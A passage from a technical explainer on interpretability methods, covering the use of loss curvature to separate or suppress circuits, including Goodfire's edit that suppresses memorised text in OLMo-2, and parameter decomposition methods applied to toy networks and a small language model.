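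A random vector would have an overlap of about 0.998 with the flat directions of the linear network. The leading 900 or so eigenvectors of the ReLU network had almost no overlap with them, except for nine that the researchers attribute to the average gradient of the outputs. The researchers could compute only 5,000 eigenvectors, but together these covered 95% of the linear network's 900 non-flat directions. The other 400,000 or so eigenvectors share the remaining 5%, so on average they must lie almost entirely among the flat directions.

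Some of this agreement comes from the design of the experiment. About 27,000 of the comparison's flat directions arise because the rescaled images hardly vary along certain directions, not because of a symmetry between layers. With the original images, the sharp division between the two groups became gradual. A small convolutional network, which applies the same few weights at every position of its input, provides a cleaner test of the flat directions. Its 11 flattest eigenvectors had overlaps close to 1 with 11 broken symmetry directions, compared with 0.055 for a random vector.

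Low curvature can therefore have different causes. In the linear layer with features at 90% and 10%, it corresponded to a computation that the model needed on few inputs. In these networks, it mostly corresponds to ways of mixing hidden neurons that barely change the function on any input. An experimenter looking for a rare circuit cannot distinguish the two cases by eigenvalue alone and also has to check on which inputs the output changes. Kühn and Rosenow expect the same broken symmetries in the MLP blocks of transformers, but they did not test a language model.

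## Experiments that separate circuits by curvature

Two experiments have used curvature to separate computations inside trained networks, although low curvature is an ambiguous sign. In 2023, two researchers gave a small image classifier two ways to reach the same answer and used the Hessian to disable either one. In 2025, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues removed the low-curvature parts of some of a language model's weights, and the model then recited far less of its training text (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*).

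### A classifier with two cues

The 2023 experiment, an early proof of concept, used two sets of 28×28 images with labels from 0 to 9. One was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For the other, the researchers generated random 6×6 black-and-white patterns, labelled them at random and enlarged them to 28×28. They then averaged digits pixel by pixel with patterns that had the same label. A network can classify the resulting images by recognising either the digit or the pattern.

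A convolutional network trained only on the mixed images classified about 95% of them correctly. It also correctly classified more than half of the pure digits and more than half of the pure patterns, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The network had therefore learned to use both cues.

To get a cleaner signal, the researchers switched to a version of the network with extra pretraining for the main experiments. This version was accurate on all three kinds of image, and quick checks suggested that the original network behaved in much the same way. But the extra training gave the network practice at each task on its own, which may have made its two circuits easier to separate.

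### Disabling one cue

Each set of images has its own loss, so a single network has one Hessian for digits and another for patterns. Suppose the aim is to damage pattern recognition and keep digit recognition. The researchers took v, a top eigenvector of the pattern Hessian, which is a direction where small changes do the most harm to pattern recognition. They collected the top eigenvectors of the digit Hessian as the rows of a matrix V. They then subtracted from v everything that lies in the span of those rows, and moved the weights along what was left:

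Δθ = t(I − VᵀV)v

The number t sets the size of the step.

Suppose a network has two weights. The digit loss has curvature 10 along (1, 0), the pattern loss has curvature 10 along v = (0.6, 0.8), and each loss has no curvature perpendicular to its own direction. A step of length 1 along v raises the pattern loss by 5 and the digit loss by 1.8. Projecting (1, 0) out of v leaves (0, 0.8). Moving the weights by that amount raises the pattern loss by about 2 and leaves the digit loss unchanged, and a larger t can make up for the weaker effect. If v lay in the span of V, nothing would remain after the projection, and the method could not damage one task without the other.

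In the real network, the targeted task ended with the highest loss and the protected task with the lowest. The loss on mixed images lay between them and was lower than their average. The researchers could disable either task, patterns or digits, and keep the other. This is better evidence of separability than an edit that works in only one direction, since a one-way result could mean only that one task is more fragile.

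The researchers concluded that the two circuits are independent, meaning that the spaces of weight directions critical to each do not overlap. They checked this only for the directions with the largest eigenvalues and left an exact definition of independence to a later post. They also argued that such an edit should leave no hidden remnant of the disabled circuit. Independence among the top directions does not establish this, because the two circuits could still share weights in directions with lower curvature, or part of the disabled circuit could survive there.

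It is also unclear how much of the separation comes from the images. Thin pen strokes and large square blocks have different pixel statistics, and under K-FAC a layer's curvature depends on the covariance of its inputs. Two image sets this different would probably have different top eigenvectors even if the network processed them similarly. The mixed images are a better test because they contain both cues, and the network's intermediate loss on them is consistent with the surviving circuit partly compensating for the lost one.

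### Why the combined loss does not separate the circuits

The steering formula needs a set of images for each circuit. Finding the circuits from the mixed images alone would be more useful, but the researchers reported that one cannot simply sort the eigenvectors of the combined loss into two groups. They postponed their explanation, though a small model shows one reason.

Let the output be y = w₁d + w₂p, where d is 1 if the image contains a digit and p is 1 if it contains a pattern. With half the squared error as the loss, the Hessians are:

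| Images | (d, p) | Hessian rows | Direction with curvature | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits only | (1, 0) | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Patterns only | (0, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Mixed | (1, 1) | (1, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

In mixed images, the two cues always occur together, so the loss depends only on the sum of the two weights. The curved direction increases both weights, while the flat direction increases one and decreases the other by the same amount. Since each direction changes both weights, neither isolates a circuit.

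When they had images for only one of the two tasks, the researchers could still find the other task's circuit reasonably well by disabling the one they knew. For cases without separate images, they developed sphere search and tried it on a network trained for modular addition. In such a network, one can treat the computation at each wave frequency as a separate circuit. The first-layer weights for each frequency form a circle when plotted.

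Sphere search adds a second network on top of the trained one to push the weights out of their minimum along certain Hessian eigenvectors. The idea is that circuits stay intact until one of them breaks, and the weights that change at that point show where it was. The circles were still recognisable after 10 units of movement, but one had broken after 15. Pushing much further takes the network to another stable configuration.

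The researchers said that they failed many times before getting this to work, and that they designed it around a very simple network that people already understood. They expected it to be the part of their work least likely to carry over to large models. Finding Hessian eigenvectors is also harder in large models, because the computation required grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The researchers suggested applying such methods to one part of a large model at a time.

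### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Some of a language model's outputs are passages it has memorised word for word, and others come from more general abilities. Merullo and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, asked whether curvature separates the weights behind these two kinds of output.

Earlier research had linked memorisation to high curvature. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024) deliberately mislabelled 1% of the images in CIFAR-10 and trained a network until it had memorised them. A mislabelled image had higher curvature than a correctly labelled one 97.4% of the time. But they measured the loss's curvature with respect to the image, not the weights, so their result supports the claim about weights only indirectly.

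Merullo and colleagues argue that the relationship between memorisation and curvature reverses when one averages over many inputs. Suppose a model has memorised one of a dataset's 1,000 inputs, with a curvature of 50 along a direction that no other input uses. That direction's average curvature is 50/1,000 = 0.05. A direction that every input uses, with a curvature of 1 each time, has an average curvature of 1. The memorised input's direction is therefore 20 times as flat on average, even though its curvature on that one input is 50 times as high.

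They describe the sharp directions of different examples as largely cancelling out. Strictly, averaging dilutes these directions rather than cancelling them, because no input's contribution to the Fisher information matrix is negative along any direction.

### Cutting a weight matrix by curvature

The method writes a weight matrix as a weighted sum of rank-one pieces, its K-FAC eigenvectors. Each piece's curvature is an input eigenvalue times an output-gradient eigenvalue. The method keeps the pieces with the highest curvature, enough to make up a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest.

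For example, if the input eigenvalues are 3 and 1 and the output-gradient eigenvalues are 4 and 1, the four pieces have curvatures 12, 4, 3 and 1, which total 20. A threshold of 60% keeps only the first piece, and a threshold of 75% keeps the first two.

The ranking ignores how much of each piece the weight matrix contains. In the quadratic approximation, deleting a piece with coefficient c and curvature λ raises the loss by ½λc². Deleting a piece with curvature 1 and coefficient 10 would raise the loss by 50, while deleting one with curvature 12 and coefficient 1 would raise it by only 6, yet the edit deletes the first before the second. The edit therefore removes the weight directions that the average input is least sensitive to, which are not necessarily the parts whose removal raises the loss least.

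### Recitation before and after the edit

The main tests used OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. The researchers estimated the two covariances from about 20 million tokens of unlabelled text. They also collected 1,000 passages from the training data that the 7-billion-parameter model had memorised, meaning that, given the first 64 tokens, it could reproduce the next 48 exactly. They used half of these passages to choose which layers to edit and how strongly, and tested on the other half. They also tested on 512 historical quotations whose last eight tokens the model could complete, none of which they had used to choose the settings.

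The best results came from editing layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32 and keeping 60% of the total curvature. Within each layer, the edit changed the two matrices applied to the MLP's input and left the output matrix unchanged.

They compared the edit with two other methods. BalancedSubnet learns which individual weights to switch off to make a given set of memorised passages less likely while preserving performance on other text. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into rank-one pieces and orders them by how much they contribute to the matrix, without using any data.

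| Model and edit | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |

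Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. It rose from 19.04 to 22.84, an increase in loss of about 0.18 per token, so the edit does some harm.

The quotations are the more informative test. BalancedSubnet was trained on memorised web passages and suppressed similar ones, but it left most of the quotations intact. The K-FAC edit suppressed both, which suggests that different kinds of memorised text depend on the same band of low-curvature pieces.

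However, SVD did almost as well on the larger model without using curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the matrix's main singular vectors may happen to line up with the high-curvature directions, but they did not test this directly. The evidence for curvature in particular therefore comes more from the smaller model and an image classifier.

The edit also suppresses memorised text rather than erasing it. When the researchers shifted the prompts' positions, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

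The image classifier was a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. The researchers trained it on ImageNet after giving 10% of the images random labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. Editing its first and last MLPs reduced the share of wrong labels it reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The share of those images it labelled correctly rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Editing with SVD instead suppressed the wrong labels equally well, but recovered fewer true ones (58.9%) and raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8%.

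This is the clearest evidence in the study for two separable computations, because the classifier must still have been able to recognise the images whose labels it had memorised. The separation between high- and low-curvature directions was generally sharper in classifiers trained with a stronger penalty on large weights, so it may depend on how a model was trained.

### What else the edit damaged

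The edited 7B model also became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts:

| Task (accuracy in %) | Unedited | K-FAC | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Science questions with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Trivia with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
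| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% on university-level maths questions but hardly changed on computer science questions. Accuracy on counting objects also fell, from 62.4% to 39.6%, though BalancedSubnet caused a large drop there as well.

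The edited model's higher accuracy on logic problems is not, by itself, evidence that the edit improved its reasoning. As an example of improvement, Merullo and colleagues show the edited model correctly evaluating "False or not (True) and False" as False. But the model reaches that answer through two errors that cancel. It wrongly treats "False or not (True)" as true, then joins the parts with "and" where its own statement of the rules requires "or". This one example does not show how the model got the other answers right.

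To look for an explanation in the activations, the researchers measured how strongly the model's hidden activations on each task lie along the input directions of high- and low-curvature pieces. In the edited layers, memorised passages activated the low-curvature directions about 1.6 times as strongly as science questions with the fact supplied, a task the edit barely affected. Simple arithmetic, which the edit damaged badly, activated those directions more strongly than ordinary text did. Trivia from memory resembled arithmetic in this respect, and Boolean expressions resembled the science questions.

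This pattern links a description in activations, which one can measure before making an edit, to the effect of that edit in weights. However, the comparison covers only a few tasks. It also uses only the input side of each piece, so it does not measure how much the rest of the network depends on the piece's output.

### Circuits or frequencies?

Since rarely used directions have low average curvature, the K-FAC edit might simply separate common computations from rare ones, whatever they compute.

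The results on facts support this reading. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of factual relation and ordered them roughly by how often the two related items appear together in the training data. Accuracy changed by only a few points on the most common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell much further on the least common ones, with a drop of 78% for the chief executives of companies. Recalling a city and recalling an executive are presumably similar operations, so the difference probably reflects frequency more than mechanism.

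Frequency may not explain everything. Merullo and colleagues say arithmetic may depend on precise, specialised structure that happens to have low curvature, rather than on memorised sums. Their edit cannot distinguish these explanations because it deletes a large band of weight directions at once. They did not show that any single direction performs an identifiable computation. The band is better described as a group of narrowly used directions than as a circuit, since it may contain many circuits along with directions that belong to none.

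The edit is also weaker evidence of separability than the classifier experiment, because it works in only one direction. It removes recitation and preserves some kinds of reasoning. The reverse edit, removing the high-curvature pieces, would probably destroy recitation as well, because a model needs its general language abilities to recite a passage. Recitation can depend on these abilities even if they do not depend on it.

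The two experiments needed different amounts of supervision. For steering, the 2023 researchers needed a labelled set of images for each circuit, so they had to know in advance what the circuits were. The K-FAC ranking needs only unlabelled text, but Merullo and colleagues used memorised passages to decide where and how strongly to cut. In *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an account of the study for a wider audience, Goodfire hopes that dataset statistics could eventually replace those passages. It also calls the method not yet mature and sometimes heavy-handed.

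### Tests and extensions in 2026

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) ran the closest independent test, in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. Their networks were small enough for them to compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly, so their results do not depend on K-FAC's assumption that activations and gradients are independent.

One experiment added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to CIFAR-10 and trained a classifier until it had learned all the labels. It then kept only the part of one layer's weights along that layer's top Fisher eigenvectors. In the first layer, 45 eigenvectors were enough for nearly full accuracy on real images, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as more eigenvectors were kept, so there was no separation.

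In a second experiment they gave 10% of the real images wrong labels. When they computed the Fisher matrix from correctly labelled images only, the top eigenvectors favoured the true task. The separation weakened in some layers when they used the full training set, and it broke down when they also ranked the eigenvectors of all layers together. This makes the method harder to use without supervision, because removing memorised errors may require first knowing which examples are errors.

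They also measured how much each example contributes to each eigenvector. Noise images contributed mainly to the low-curvature end of the spectrum, as the averaging argument predicts. But the contribution of wrongly labelled images relative to correctly labelled ones was constant across the whole spectrum, so memorisation does not always produce the same pattern.

Memorised examples do not always have their own directions. Bernstein and colleagues took a single example and deleted the nine weight directions it was most sensitive to. When the example was a noise image, accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%. When it was a wrongly labelled image, accuracy on the other wrongly labelled images was still 99.8%. The noise images seem to share some of their storage, while the memorised labels are closer to having one direction per example.

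A test on small transformers gave a result closer to the language-model one. Each transformer saw pairs of numbers that followed a hidden linear rule and had to infer the rule to predict the next value. Late in training, the transformers memorised the rules they had practised and became worse at new ones. Keeping only the top Fisher directions of one MLP worsened performance on the memorised rules but improved it on new ones, recovering about half of what had been lost since its peak earlier in training. The same edit to the attention layer in that block worsened performance on both.

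Bernstein and colleagues also analysed a linear model that explains why such edits can damage abilities they weren't meant to affect. Its inputs contain some useful features and many random "barcode" features, which let the model memorise wrong labels. Deleting the barcode features improves predictions on new data. But if a useful feature is weak enough, its direction mixes with the barcode directions, and cutting by curvature removes some of both. Weak but useful features could explain why OLMo-2 lost facts and arithmetic, though nobody has tested that.

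No independent group appears to have replicated the OLMo-2 results, though a publicly available re-implementation of the edit, *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, makes doing so easier.

Other researchers have used low-curvature directions for the opposite purpose, to add new information. In *CurvDelta*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) estimate curvature from 256 passages of web text that represent the behaviour they want to preserve, then fine-tune a language model by changing its weights only in directions with low curvature under K-FAC. The models learned maths or programming about as well as models trained with competing methods, and kept more of their general knowledge. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses a similar restriction to edit a model in successive rounds without undoing earlier edits.

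This seems to conflict with the findings of Merullo and colleagues. If low-curvature directions hold facts, writing along them should damage those facts, yet the general knowledge that Xiao and colleagues tested included trivia from memory. The size of the change may explain the difference. In the quadratic approximation, harm grows with the square of the change, so a small addition along a flat direction can be safe even where deleting everything stored along it is not.

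## Splitting weights into parts by ablation

Unlike the K-FAC edit, parameter decomposition tries to separate the weights into individual circuits. It searches for a set of vectors that add up to the network's weights. During training, it repeatedly removes some of these vectors, wholly or partly, to find which ones the network needs on each input.

### Four requirements

Bushnaq and colleagues call these vectors parameter components and set four requirements for them. The components must sum to the network's weights, and each must be simple. The network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and the rest must be removable in any combination.

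The first requirement rules out components that describe some other network that happens to behave the same way, and the last prevents the whole network from counting as a single component. The third rules out a less obvious kind of spurious decomposition. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 3, and the data contain only the inputs 1 and 2. The model could be split into one component with weight 3 for the input 1, another with weight 3 for the input 2, and a remainder of −3 that is used for neither input. The three add up to the model's weight of 3, and for each input, one component gives the correct output when the other two are removed, even though the model has no separate mechanisms for multiplying 1 and multiplying 2.

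The third requirement rules this out, because on input 1, keeping the second component along with the first changes the output from 3 to 6. The same argument rules out a decomposition with one invented component for each training example, which would amount to a lookup table.

If the components that an input doesn't need can be removed in any combination without changing the output, then explanations of single inputs can be merged. For example, if one input needs components 1 and 2, and another needs components 2 and 5, then a network made of components 1, 2 and 5 must give the right output on both.

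### Causal importance

A network needs different components on different inputs, so a method that describes circuits as weights still involves activations. A component's causal importance is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the network needs it on a given input. At 0, an experimenter can remove all or part of the component without changing the output. At 0.95, they can remove up to 5% of it, and at 1, none.

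For the toy network from the first section, with one component for each neuron's weights, the values are:

| | Input A = (1, 0) | Input B = (0, 1) | Input C = (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1's component | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 2's component | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The components are the same for all three inputs, and only their importance changes. In practice, a learned function predicts each component's importance from the network's activations.

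The choice of data therefore affects the components too. If the data contained only A and B, the network's two weights of −1 would never affect the output, because each would only push an inactive neuron further below zero. A decomposition could then separate them out as parts that no input uses. They do matter on input C, where removing them would raise the output from 4 to 13.

### The attribution-based method

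Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. Each component has an entry for every weight in the network. For each batch of inputs, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then adds up only the components with the highest estimates, runs the network with the resulting weights, and adjusts the components to bring the output closer to that of the original network.

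The experimenter chooses in advance the average number of components to keep per input. If that average is two and the batch has 100 inputs, the method keeps the 200 highest scores across the batch, so some inputs can use more components than others. A further loss measures the gap between the sum of the components and the network's actual weights. Another penalises the singular values of the active components' matrices, which favours components that have low rank and span few layers.

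The first test used the network that reproduces five features through two hidden neurons. Its input matrix has one column per feature, and an input with only one feature uses only that feature's column, so the expected mechanisms are the five columns. Singular value decomposition cannot find all five, because a matrix of rank two has at most two singular components. The attribution-based method recovered all five directions almost exactly, but the learned columns were about 11% too short. Braun and colleagues suspect this is because the penalty for complexity conflicts with the need to reproduce the output.

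In the second test, a network with 50 neurons had to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, so the functions had to share neurons. The method found a component for each function. The researchers then tested directly whether the components were separable by removing half of them at a time. The output usually changed little if they kept the components the current input needed, but the error was much larger if they removed those too. The components were only approximately separable, because some of them also carried part of a second function.

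A third network computed the same functions with its 50 neurons split between two layers. The learned components spanned both layers, though more of them mixed two functions.

### The stochastic method

The attribution-based method scales poorly because a hundred components take a hundred times as much memory as the network. Its results also depend heavily on how many components the experimenter chooses to keep, and the gradients it uses to predict the effect of removing components often predict it badly. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced the parts of the method behind all three problems.

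To save memory, the stochastic method splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. Each subcomponent consists of a reading direction and a writing direction, like a K-FAC eigenvector. A matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one subcomponent of it takes 3,840 numbers to store. There can be more subcomponents than the rank of the matrix, which lets the method separate computations in superposition. Several subcomponents may later form one parameter component.

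Learned causal importances replace both the gradient scores and the fixed number of active components. For each subcomponent, a separate, very small network predicts the importance g from a single number, the activation along the subcomponent's reading direction. The method then multiplies all the subcomponents at once, each by a random number between its g and 1, and compares the resulting output with the original network's.

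If the importance g is too low for a subcomponent that the output depends on, some of the random multipliers will damage the output, and training will raise g. A separate penalty pushes every g down where this doesn't damage the output. The method therefore tests full and partial removals directly, whereas Local Loss Landscape Decomposition infers their effects from gradients.

The stochastic method matched the known columns more closely than its predecessor did. In the table, a direction score of 1 means the learned and known columns are parallel, and a length ratio of 1 means they are equally long.

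| Toy network | Attribution-based: direction, length | Stochastic: direction, length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |

Bushnaq and colleagues also inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the middle of each network. A correct decomposition of the smaller network has five subcomponents for the features and two for the identity matrix, because that matrix has rank two. The stochastic method found all seven and left its spare subcomponents close to zero. The attribution-based method failed on this network.

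The two methods gave different results for the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Both divided the matrix entering the neurons into 100 parts, one per function. For the matrix leaving them, the attribution-based method again found about 100 parts, while the stochastic method found 50 subcomponents that generally act as a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which result to expect, but they now consider the 100-part result a mistake caused by a poor choice of how many components to keep. Even in a toy model, the "known mechanisms" can include some that researchers worked out only after seeing a decomposition.

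The penalty on importances also needs tuning. When it was too weak, several subcomponents responded to the same function. When it was too strong, the block in the output matrix broke into roughly one piece per function. But in that case the importances fell well below 1 and the network's output became less accurate, so an experimenter could notice the problem without knowing the right answer.

Results on the five-feature and 40-feature networks were stable across random starts. The method also handled a network with three layers, 51 neurons and 102 functions, which was too deep for its predecessor. But results on the two- and three-layer networks still depended on the random start, and the researchers suspected that unlucky initial values were the cause.

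A November 2025 study extended the stochastic method to small transformers and used it to decompose one layer of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues credit the study with identifying induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy task. These attention heads continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. But nobody had yet checked whether decompositions from the stochastic method remain accurate under the most damaging removals.

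### The adversarial method

Random removals can miss combinations of subcomponents that change the output a lot when removed together. Suppose that, of 1,000 subcomponents thought to be unneeded, half each add 0.01 to the output and half each subtract 0.01. Removing a random fraction of each typically changes the output by about 0.1, because most of the effects cancel. Removing only the 500 positive ones changes it by 5.

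Bushnaq and colleagues described the adversarial version in an April 2026 paper. It looks for such combinations during training. It starts with a set of multipliers and repeatedly adjusts them to make the network's output as different as possible from the original. Each multiplier must stay between its subcomponent's importance and 1, so the search can remove only what the decomposition has marked as unneeded. Training then changes the subcomponents and importances so that these removals affect the output less. The method also keeps random removals.

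It also stores the difference between each weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents as an extra piece, so that together they add up exactly to the original matrix. Training treats this extra piece as always removable. A single transformer now predicts all the importances from the activations of every layer, so each prediction can depend on activity elsewhere in the network.

Another addition discourages subcomponents that combine unrelated functions. In the toy network, the output weights (1, 3) form a rank-one matrix, so they can remain a single subcomponent needed on both inputs, A and B. They can also split into (1, 0), needed only on A, and (0, 3), needed only on B. The ordinary penalty is the same for both options because each input needs one subcomponent either way. The new penalty multiplies each importance by log₂(1 + n), where n is the subcomponent's total importance over the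 batch. On a batch of A and B, the average penalty per input is about 1.58 for the single subcomponent and 1 for the pair, so training favours the split.

Bushnaq and colleagues still saw signs that some subcomponents had two unrelated roles, one when the activation along the reading direction was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. They are not confident that their measure of simplicity is the best.

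### A decomposed language model

Their main test used a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large text collection. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and activations to predictions. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text.

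The quality of the reconstruction depended on what they removed:

| Subcomponents in the network | Loss on new text | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random partial removals | 2.84 | 27% |
| Each scaled down to its importance | 2.99 | 9% |

The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss. Keeping only the parts the decomposition marks as important therefore gives a model about as good as the original was after 9% of its training. Replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features gave a figure of 10%, although the two models may not be comparable on this measure.

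Adversarial removals did far more damage, as measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as they differ. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful multipliers, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. The decomposition therefore does not meet the third requirement in its strict form, since removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents can destroy the model's predictions.

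Bushnaq and colleagues argue against requiring complete robustness. Inactive circuits in superposition still produce a little noise, and a persistent adversary can choose removals that make the noise add up, as in the example with 1,000 subcomponents. A description without those circuits would still predict the model's behaviour in almost every case of interest. However, they think they can achieve much more robustness than this, and they do not know how much is needed before explanations of single inputs can be safely combined.

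### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders replace MLP layers with wider networks, whereas every combination of subcomponents is a possible setting of the original network's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the two methods by replacing all four MLP layers of the language model. The adversarial decomposition increased the loss less than transcoders did, whether the researchers matched the two on active parts per matrix, active parts per layer or active parameters.

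The decomposition had an advantage in the initial comparison because it was trained to reproduce the model's output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce individual layers. When the researchers also matched the training objectives, it no longer had a clear lead. But it depended less on the objective it was trained on than the transcoders did, since they did worse when tested on a different one.

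Bushnaq and colleagues measured interpretability by showing another language model several inputs that use a part and one that doesn't, and asking it to find the odd one out. Subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer and better than those trained on the final output, but only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. They argue that this cut-off is justified because such small values contributed almost nothing to reconstruction.

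The clearest advantage was less feature splitting, the tendency of a larger dictionary to divide broad features into ever narrower ones. The researchers repeated the decomposition with half to four times as many available subcomponents. The number used regularly stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, with similar sparsity and accuracy. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all of their features whether the dictionary had 4,000 or 32,000.

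This agrees with the argument for requiring that subcomponents be removable in any combination. If the method split one computation into narrow, overlapping copies, switching on several copies together would make the output too large. A stable number of subcomponents is good evidence against such splitting, but separate runs could use the same number and still divide the weights differently.

### Attention spread across heads

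Subcomponents can also extend across several attention heads. The decomposed model stacks the query matrices of a layer's six heads into one matrix and the key matrices into another. An attention score is then a sum with one term for each pair of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent. Each term depends on the dot product of what the two subcomponents write, and the changes of basis inside a head described earlier do not affect this dot product.

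In the second of the four layers, the model needs one query subcomponent on 97% of tokens and one key subcomponent on nearly all of them. In several heads, these two subcomponents interact most strongly when the query and key positions are close together. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, every head that had attended strongly to recent tokens attended to them much less. Removing any other query subcomponent in the layer had no visible effect on this behaviour.

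The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Deleting the query weights would probably damage both behaviours, so those weights are not a separable circuit for either one. Deleting the punctuation key might affect only the attention to boundaries, though nobody has tested this.

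Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it affects the output mostly when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. A query has an effect only if it matches a key at an earlier position. When nothing matches, the subcomponent can have a large activation without being causally important to the output.

### Six subcomponents or 150

To trace a circuit for one prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importances for that prediction alone. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". They searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction twice, once with adversarial removals and once by deleting all the subcomponents judged unimportant.

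| Method of pruning | Subcomponents left | Probability of "her" with only these | Under adversarial removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| Simple deletion | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that the princess is female to the next position, and the other two detect the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. The six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". They are an incomplete explanation, though, because they leave out what suppresses other predictions, so restoring some of the deleted subcomponents can outweigh their effect. Bushnaq and colleagues think much existing research on circuits has this problem, because it tests a circuit only with everything else removed.

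The larger circuit is better evidence, though it is also incomplete. On "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his", the adversarial search found 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the first prompt. The subcomponents that carry femaleness were absent, as expected. Because the two circuits overlap so much, removing the whole circuit for one pronoun would probably also damage the model's prediction of the other.

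### Editing one subcomponent

The emoticon edit mentioned in the first section changed one of six subcomponents in the third layer that respond mainly to the opening characters of emoticons. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the vector it reads and replaced the vector it writes with one that raises the score of the letter "o", the mouth in the surprised-face emoticon.

They compared this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small change to the same matrix. With 947 examples, LoRA produced fewer side effects than the hand edit, both near emoticons and in ordinary text. With ten examples, it did better near emoticons but worse elsewhere. The hand edit needed no training examples once the decomposition existed, but it needed a subcomponent with a narrow enough role. The edit changes what a circuit writes rather than removing the circuit, so it does not show that removal would leave everything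 else intact.

### Grouping subcomponents

A mechanism may need several subcomponents in several matrices, so researchers have to group subcomponents into components. The grouping affects which parts can be removed. If the effects of two subcomponents cancel, removing only one changes the network's output, but removing both as a single component does not. The adversarial method tests subcomponents before grouping them, so its test is stricter than necessary for whole components.

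Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents that tend to be important at the same position in a text. This grouping can miss a mechanism whose parts work at different positions, such as the query and key of an induction head. The researchers hardly used these groups in their analysis because individual subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret.

Mayner compared this approach with grouping by curvature or gradients in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an unreviewed report on Goodfire's sharing site. Mayner kept the learned subcomponents fixed and changed only the similarity measure used to group them. Co-activation treats two subcomponents as similar if they are important on the same inputs. Fisher similarity compares them by the gradients of the output, and the K-FAC measure also accounts for the parameters.

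The main test used 20 decompositions of toy networks that compute many functions with shared neurons. Fifteen came from the stochastic method and five from the adversarial one. Mayner scored each grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the known mechanisms and about 0 for a random grouping. A second benchmark used 27 artificial decompositions, each built around a known grouping.

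| Measure of similarity | 20 toy decompositions | 27 planted decompositions |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activation | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| K-FAC | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Fisher | −0.01 | 0.36 |

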